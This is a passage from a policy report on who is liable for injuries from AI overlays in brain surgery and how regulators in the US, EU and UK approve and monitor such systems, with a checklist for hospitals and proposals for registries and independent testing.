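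No-fault compensation would spare the patient having to prove which of the four cases applied. New Zealand's public accident scheme covers injuries caused by treatment without proof of negligence, and in return patients generally can't sue for compensation. A patient whose surgeon followed correct advice and tore the artery anyway could get help there, while a negligence claim would probably fail. The main objection is that nobody may have to find out why the injury happened. If a scheme paid for a stroke caused by a bad outline without investigating it, the software that drew the outline could stay in use at other hospitals.

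For now, it is probably best for the hospital to pay the patient when either the surgeon or the software was at fault, and then settle with the software's maker. The hospital is the only party that routinely has both the patient's records and the recording of the operation. If it has lost the recording, it should have to prove that the software was not to blame. That would give it a reason to keep the recording, and patients would not lose claims because of missing evidence they never controlled.

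## Approval and supervision by regulators and hospitals

Regulators and hospitals can keep a guidance system out of the operating theatre, or remove it, before a patient is hurt, while courts deal with it only after. The table shows how an overlay like London's moves from a trial into ordinary use.

| Point | Who can stop it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | Surgeon, sponsor, ethics committee and often the regulator | Switch it off, or suspend the trial |
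| First sale | The FDA in the United States, an independent assessment body in Europe and Britain | Refuse clearance or a certificate |
| Software update | The same bodies, and the hospital | Demand a new review, or decline to install it |
| Purchase | Hospital | Refuse to buy it |
| Routine use | Surgeon, hospital, manufacturer and regulator | Switch it off, withdraw it or recall it |

Outside control is tightest during a trial. The Health Research Authority (HRA) oversees all clinical trials of AI health technology in Britain's National Health Service. But it can be unclear when a trial has ended. The London group retrained its software after every operation, and a hospital could go on doing that for years. If those later operations counted as research, an ethics committee would have to approve the work and patients would have to consent to it. If they counted as ordinary care, neither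 safeguard might apply. The HRA (2026) has asked for clearer rules on when work with AI counts as research.

### Clearance in the United States

Most moderate-risk devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route. The manufacturer picks a device already legally on sale, called the predicate, and shows that the new one has the same intended use. If the technology differs, the manufacturer must also show that the difference raises no new kind of safety question and that the new device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate. Low- or moderate-risk devices with no suitable predicate can use the De Novo route. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which normally requires clinical evidence.

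An overlay on live video doesn't clearly belong to either of the first two routes. The manufacturer could name a navigation system as the predicate, since both help surgeons find their way. But a navigation system shows an instrument's position on a scan, while an overlay interprets a picture, and the FDA might decide that a misread picture is a new kind of danger. The overlay would then have to take the De Novo route. It could serve as the predicate for later overlays, so the evidence the FDA accepted for it would influence what competitors had to show.

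The FDA can ask for clinical data in a 510(k) submission when laboratory tests can't show whether a device is safe and effective, but it usually doesn't. It cleared Stealth AXiS without clinical data. Reuters reports that most AI devices don't have to be tested on patients. Alexander Everhart, a specialist in device regulation at Washington University in St. Louis, told Reuters that manufacturers get devices through FDA review by citing older ones that had no AI. He thinks the FDA's traditional approach is "not up to the task" of ensuring AI devices are safe.

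Developers can reasonably test some parts of a guidance system without patients. A 3D-printed head, for example, is a better test of instrument tracking than a real operation. But tests like this can't show whether a surgeon will follow a wrong outline. Before clearing any overlay, the FDA could ask for a study in which surgeons use it on a simulator, without patients, and some of the outlines are deliberately wrong.

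American law exempts some software that advises doctors, but not software that analyses medical images, so a manufacturer could not easily avoid review by calling its overlay "decision support". The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026, but guidance can't change the limit on image analysis, which is in the statute.

The FDA's broader guidance on AI in devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), was still a draft in July 2026, eighteen months after it came out. The final version is on the "B-list", the lower-priority group on the FDA's guidance agenda, along with guidance on how companies should report tests of how people use a device. The AI draft's appendices cover usability testing and include an example of a model card, a short standard summary of a model. A card with test results would have helped hospitals considering Stealth AXiS,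 whose public summary gives no accuracy figure for its tracing of nerve pathways. Manufacturers can follow the draft now, but even the final version will only be a recommendation.

### Changing the software after clearance

A manufacturer normally needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For software that improves with each batch of recordings, this could mean a submission every few months. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer can instead agree a set of future changes with the FDA in advance. The plan describes the changes, sets the test method and pass criteria for each, and assesses the risks. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that plans are available under all three routes, and that the guidance also covers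 when a change needs a new submission.

A plan could sensibly cover retraining the London software's sella outline on more patients. But the second version added the carotid arteries, which gave surgeons a new kind of information that could mislead them if it was wrong. A change like that would probably need a fresh review.

The plan's pass mark needs to be set carefully, because small losses in accuracy can add up. If the plan allows any update whose Dice score is no more than one point below that of the version it replaces, ten updates could each pass and together lower the sella score from 86.4% to 76.4%. The manufacturer can prevent this by comparing each update with the version the FDA first cleared. A chain of 510(k) clearances has the same weakness, because each new device can become the predicate for the next. The plan should also limit how often the outline touches an artery, since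 this can happen even when the Dice score is high.

### The loss of FDA reviewers

FDA oversight depends on staff who can evaluate neural networks. Five current and former FDA scientists told Reuters that the agency now has fewer of them. One unit that assessed AI in medical imaging had grown to about 40 people by early 2025, but about 15 then lost their jobs or chose to leave during the Trump administration's cost-cutting. Another unit, which wrote policy on digital devices, lost about a third of its staff of around 30. Two former employees said the workload had nearly doubled for some reviewers.

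Andrew Nixon, a spokesman for the department that includes the FDA, replied that the agency holds AI devices to the same rigorous standards as any other product and is still recruiting specialists. In the reply as Reuters reported it, he neither confirmed nor disputed the numbers, which come from unnamed insiders. The departures do not show that the FDA has cleared a dangerous device it would have caught had the staff stayed.

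The risk to the imaging unit's work is still a concern. Its scientists tried to "break" models by testing them in many clinical situations, and checked whether performance fell over time. Overlays need this testing because they can score well on average but still fail on distorted anatomy. The FDA has now authorised at least 1,357 AI devices, twice as many as by the end of 2022.

### Two laws in the European Union

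The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs treatment into a higher risk class the more harm a wrong decision could do. An overlay used next to a carotid artery would probably go into one of the two highest classes. A notified body would have to examine it before sale and could later suspend its certificate. Notified bodies are independent organisations that national governments have authorised to assess products.

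The law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that the EU's AI Act also treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body to assess it. The manufacturer must then meet the Act's rules on training data, logging, accuracy and human oversight as well as device law.

These rules don't apply yet because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law dated 8 July, postponed them. Stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment and education, have until 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including surgical guidance, has until 2 August 2028. The Act generally exempts systems already on sale before that date until their design changes significantly.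 An overlay launched in early 2028 might therefore be exempt for years, depending on whether retraining counts as a significant change.

The Act's coverage is also somewhat unclear when only part of a product uses AI. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) reports that MedTech Europe, the manufacturers' association, has asked the European Commission whether the whole system counts as AI or only the part that uses it. In a system like TruDi, machine learning labels the anatomy and ordinary calculation tracks the instrument. If only the labelling counts, the Act's checks would not cover the tracking, which is linked to most of the reported injuries, although device law still would.

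Manufacturers object to being regulated under two laws at once. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), the association MedTech Europe complains that industrial AI was exempted but medical devices were not, and says it wanted a single route through device law. It may still get that route. Taylor Wessing says the Commission will be able to switch off AI Act requirements that duplicate device law. A revision of device law that the Commission proposed in December 2025 would go further, making device law the main framework and applying the AI Act only to a limited extent.

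A single assessment would protect patients just as well if it kept the substance of both laws. The logging rules matter most for guidance, because without a log nobody can reconstruct a silent failure. The AI Act also requires hospitals that use high-risk systems to put trained people in charge of oversight, suspend a system they have reason to think is a risk, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That minimum is short for surgery, since patients often sue years after an operation.

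### Britain's plans

Great Britain still regulates devices under rules from 2002, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces. Independent approved bodies assess the riskier products, but manufacturers of devices in the lowest class declare for themselves that they comply. In 2025 the MHRA set up an independent National Commission to propose better rules for AI. The commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026, and the government accepted all of them on 6 October, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026).

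The law has not changed yet. Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) says the MHRA has promised a detailed plan by spring 2027. By then, the MHRA will also consult on new classes for software and on judging a product's purpose by its function, design and setting as well as by the manufacturer's description. The second proposal would matter for an overlay that its developers call a training tool but that the surgeon sees just before opening the bone.

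HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that many AI products now enter the market in the self-declared class and that the Commission thinks some need more scrutiny. In an earlier call for evidence, 73% of respondents did not think the current rules ensure safety and performance, and 61% thought the rules require too little clinical evidence. But techUK's *Safe, Fast and Trusted* reports that two-thirds of the industry respondents thought the rules restrict innovation. Both complaints could be fair, because a manufacturer may have to produce a lot of paperwork without ever testing whether surgeons do better with its product.

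The best-known recommendation is staged authorisation, which MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to a learner driver's L-plates. A new system would start under close supervision, and the MHRA would fully authorise it only after it had performed well in real use. An overlay might begin in three or four hospitals that record and review every operation. The danger is that a provisional licence becomes an ordinary launch, and the company gathers from patients the evidence it should have collected beforehand. Giving the licence an expiry date and telling patients that it is provisional would help.

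The Commission also wants the MHRA to monitor AI products throughout their working life. Lawrence Tallon, the agency's chief executive, told the BBC that after authorisation these products "learn, they adapt, they drift", according to Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up*. The London overlay, however, changes only when someone retrains it, so a regulator could require approval for each version. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report* supports change plans like the American ones but notes that British regulations don't yet provide for them. Burges Salmon says draft guidance is due by December 2026.

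The AI Airlock is the MHRA's scheme for working through such problems with real products. For its second phase, which ran until March 2026, the agency chose seven technologies from 51 applicants. MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) lists uses such as note-taking, cancer diagnosis and the detection of eye disease, but not surgery. Two of the programme's findings still apply to surgery. BioSpace's press release *The Regulation Of New Medical Tech Is Becoming A Lifelong Process* quotes the programme's report as concluding that the type of change to a product doesn't determine how much the change matters. For example, moving an overlay from the second monitor to the main one doesn't change the network, but could make surgeons follow the overlay more readily. The report also found that people check a system less carefully as it proves reliable.

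The Department of Health and Social Care is giving the Airlock £1.2 million a year until 2029, according to the MHRA. The Airlock's third phase focuses on monitoring products in use. A separate London scheme may suit an overlay better. The MHRA's *Pioneering AI health innovations regulatory sandbox launched* describes a plan for up to ten manufacturers to use their AI devices on NHS patients under the agency's supervision.

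### A system built inside a hospital

A hospital in Great Britain that builds a device and uses it only on its own patients is, broadly, not putting it on the market, so it doesn't need the approval mark that a company would. EU law has a similar exemption, but the hospital must run a quality system, explain why no product on sale would do the job, publish a declaration about the device and review how it performs. Because no notified body assesses such a device, it may also fall outside the AI Act's high-risk rules.

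The exemption might not cover the London system. University College London and the hospital trust are separate legal bodies, so lawyers would first have to settle which of them made the system. If the trust passed the software to another trust, the exemption would generally end.

Hospitals in England also have to follow NHS safety standards for health software. DCB0129 applies to the software's maker and DCB0160 to the organisation using it. Each requires a list of hazards, a written safety case and a named clinician who takes responsibility for them. A hospital that builds its own overlay has to meet both standards, so it judges the safety of its own work.

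A good argument for letting hospitals do this is that the London team could correct faults between operating sessions, which would have been impossible if every version had needed a certificate. But outside a trial, a hospital with the same freedom could change the software every week without any outsider looking at it. A modest safeguard would be for a surgeon and an engineer from another hospital to approve each version before anyone uses it on a patient.

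### What a hospital should do

Clearance doesn't show that a system works with a particular hospital's cameras, surgeons and patients. The hospital has to check this itself, and the following checklist is one way to do so.

| Step | Before surgeons use the system | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Check that the cleared use matches the planned one. Get test results for each structure and for difficult anatomy | The manufacturer won't supply results for the arteries |
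| Local testing | Run the software on 60 consecutive operations, out of the surgeons' sight | The outline covers an artery in two of them |
| Training and permission | Keep a list of approved surgeons, each of whom has passed a simulator test with wrong outlines and a sudden loss of guidance | The surgeon is not on the list |
| Version control | Turn off automatic updates, show the version number on the screen and keep the previous version ready | The number is not the approved one |
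| Switching off | Name a clinician and a deputy who can withdraw the system at once | Either of them has doubts |
| Review | Set dates: after three months, then every year and after every update | The review is overdue |

Hospitals should also assess free updates as they would a purchase, because a new AI function can add dangers. A hospital that already owned TruDi might have seen no reason to assess it again when Acclarent added AI.

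According to HTN, the Commission wants contracts to list the risk controls each side must provide, so that staff aren't left with the whole burden after installation. For an overlay, the contract should give the hospital access to the logs, notice of every change and the right to refuse an update without losing support.

Sixty operations would take the London hospital about four months. If none of them had an overlap, the 95% upper bound on the overlap rate would be 5%, so a local test can't confirm a limit of 1 in 200, but it can catch software that fails badly in a new place. Software that covers an artery in 1 operation in 10 has a 99% chance of doing so at least twice in 60, compared with 4% for software that just meets the limit. Stopping after a single overlap would reject good software about a quarter of the time, but someone should still find out why the overlap happened.

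A test is a better basis for permitting a surgeon to use the system than a fixed number of operations. A review that Peregrin cites found that surgeons usually needed 20 to 30 cases to become proficient with AI-enabled robots in spine surgery, which would take five to seven months for a surgeon who does 50 pituitary operations a year. But Peter Nakaji, the Arizona neurosurgeon, says that nobody has yet worked out the learning curve for AI in brain surgery. The test also has to include enough wrong outlines. If passing means rejecting all of them, a surgeon who follows 30% of wrong outlines would pass a test with five about 17% of the time, and a test with ten about 3% of the time. The hospital should mix the wrong outlines with correct ones over several sessions, or surgeons will learn to reject everything.

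The person who can switch the system off should have had no part in building or choosing it. They shouldn't need proof of a fault, because surgeons can operate without the overlay and a pause of a few weeks does little harm. Turning it back on should require a second person's agreement. If the clinician in charge is away and the deputy can't be reached, the system should stay off that day.

People check a reliable system less, so each review should cover the surgeons as well as the software. Reviewers can count how often surgeons still use the Doppler probe and how often they state a plan before looking at the overlay. They should also ask whether the system is worth keeping, since even a safe overlay that nobody uses needs updates, training and monitoring.

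A small hospital may not have the staff to do all this. Jennifer Dixon, who runs the British charity the Health Foundation, says in the MHRA announcement that the real test will be whether the NHS has the capacity and skills to monitor AI. The government plans a "readiness toolbox" for hospitals, but staff would still have to watch the recordings. Several hospitals could share a review team, or a small hospital could wait until a larger one has published its results.

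### Proposals for stronger supervision

**Regulators and hospitals should ask for more evidence the more a system directs the surgeon.** This fits the Airlock's conclusion that assessment should consider a product's clinical role and autonomy. For brain surgery, the levels might look like this.

| What the software does | Evidence before routine use |
|---|---|
| Sorts recordings for review after surgery | Accuracy on recordings |
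| Outlines structures when the surgeon asks | Also a limit on dangerous overlaps, and simulator tests with wrong outlines |
| Recommends where to cut or when to go on | Also a comparison in patients |
| Stops or moves an instrument | Also tests in which it fails during a movement |

Manufacturers would have an incentive to describe a system that gives advice as one that only gives information. An outline of the area where it is safe to open the bone, for example, is already close to a recommendation. A system's level also doesn't always match how dangerous it is, since a robotic arm that stops at a boundary might prevent more injuries than it causes. Regulators should therefore assign levels based on how surgeons use a system in simulations, and allow exceptions if the manufacturer can show that an error would be easy to notice and undo.

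**Registries should be compulsory.** Hospitals would report every operation in which they used guidance, with the software version and any injury. Suppose a registry covered 5,000 pituitary operations a year and surgeons normally injured a carotid artery in 0.3% of them. It would record 15 of these injuries a year on average. If regulators investigated whenever the annual total reached 24, chance alone would trigger an investigation about once in 50 years. If the software doubled the risk, they would have a nearly nine in ten chance of noticing within a year. A single hospital doing 200 operations a year would average 0.6 injuries normally and 1.2 at the doubled risk, a difference too small for it to detect.

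Registries take staff time, and hospitals may leave out embarrassing cases. Registries also can't easily show that AI guidance caused a rise in complications, because surgeons may use it mostly in difficult patients. Recording every pituitary operation, with or without guidance, would make the comparison fairer but add to the work. There is still a strong case for making registries compulsory, because a voluntary registry is likely to miss the hospitals with the worst results.

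Hospitals should put recorders in operating theatres to capture the endoscope picture, the overlay and the room, so that reviewers can find errors that nobody noticed at the time. Storage would be easy, since two cameras running for three hours in each of 200 operations a year would fill about 2.7 terabytes at ordinary video quality, which fits on one hard drive. The more serious problem is that staff may fear discipline or a lawsuit and speak less freely, which could make surgery less safe. Hospitals could limit routine access to the review team, but they couldn't promise to keep a recording from a court.

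Nakaji told Peregrin that patients should be asked in advance to let AI collect information on how their operations went, and that surgeons should share it. He says American privacy law is a major reason community hospitals don't take part. Their recordings would be especially useful because developers have trained most video systems at specialist centres.

Someone other than the manufacturer should test the software. An independent laboratory could keep recordings from many hospitals and never release them, as the PitVis contest organisers did with their eight test operations. It could run every version of every overlay on the same recordings, allowing a fair comparison, which published scores don't. The need is greater if the FDA has lost many of the people who used to do this kind of probing. Manufacturers would object to the cost and delay, and the laboratory would have to keep adding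 new patients. Rare anatomy would be hard to collect in any one country.

Safety results for AI devices should be published. The National Commission wants the public to be able to search for safety information about a particular device, including adverse incidents. Hospitals could use this service to compare products, and patients could check what a surgeon had told them. An error rate reveals almost nothing about how a network works, so manufacturers would have a weak case for withholding it as a trade secret. They could object with more reason that raw incident counts mislead, as the TruDi reports may have done, so the service should also give the number of operations.

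Professional bodies have backed the general direction of regulation more than any particular rule. In the MHRA announcement, Tim Mitchell, chair of the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, whose members include Britain's surgical colleges, praises the Commission for balancing the benefits of AI against its risks. The Royal College of Radiologists supports monitoring AI devices in use. The Toronto neurosurgeon Michael Fehlings, speaking for himself about robots in spine surgery, is more critical of his own field. He told Peregrin in the American College of Surgeons' magazine that the focus is on developing technology "rather than conducting rigorous studies that examine clinical outcomes".
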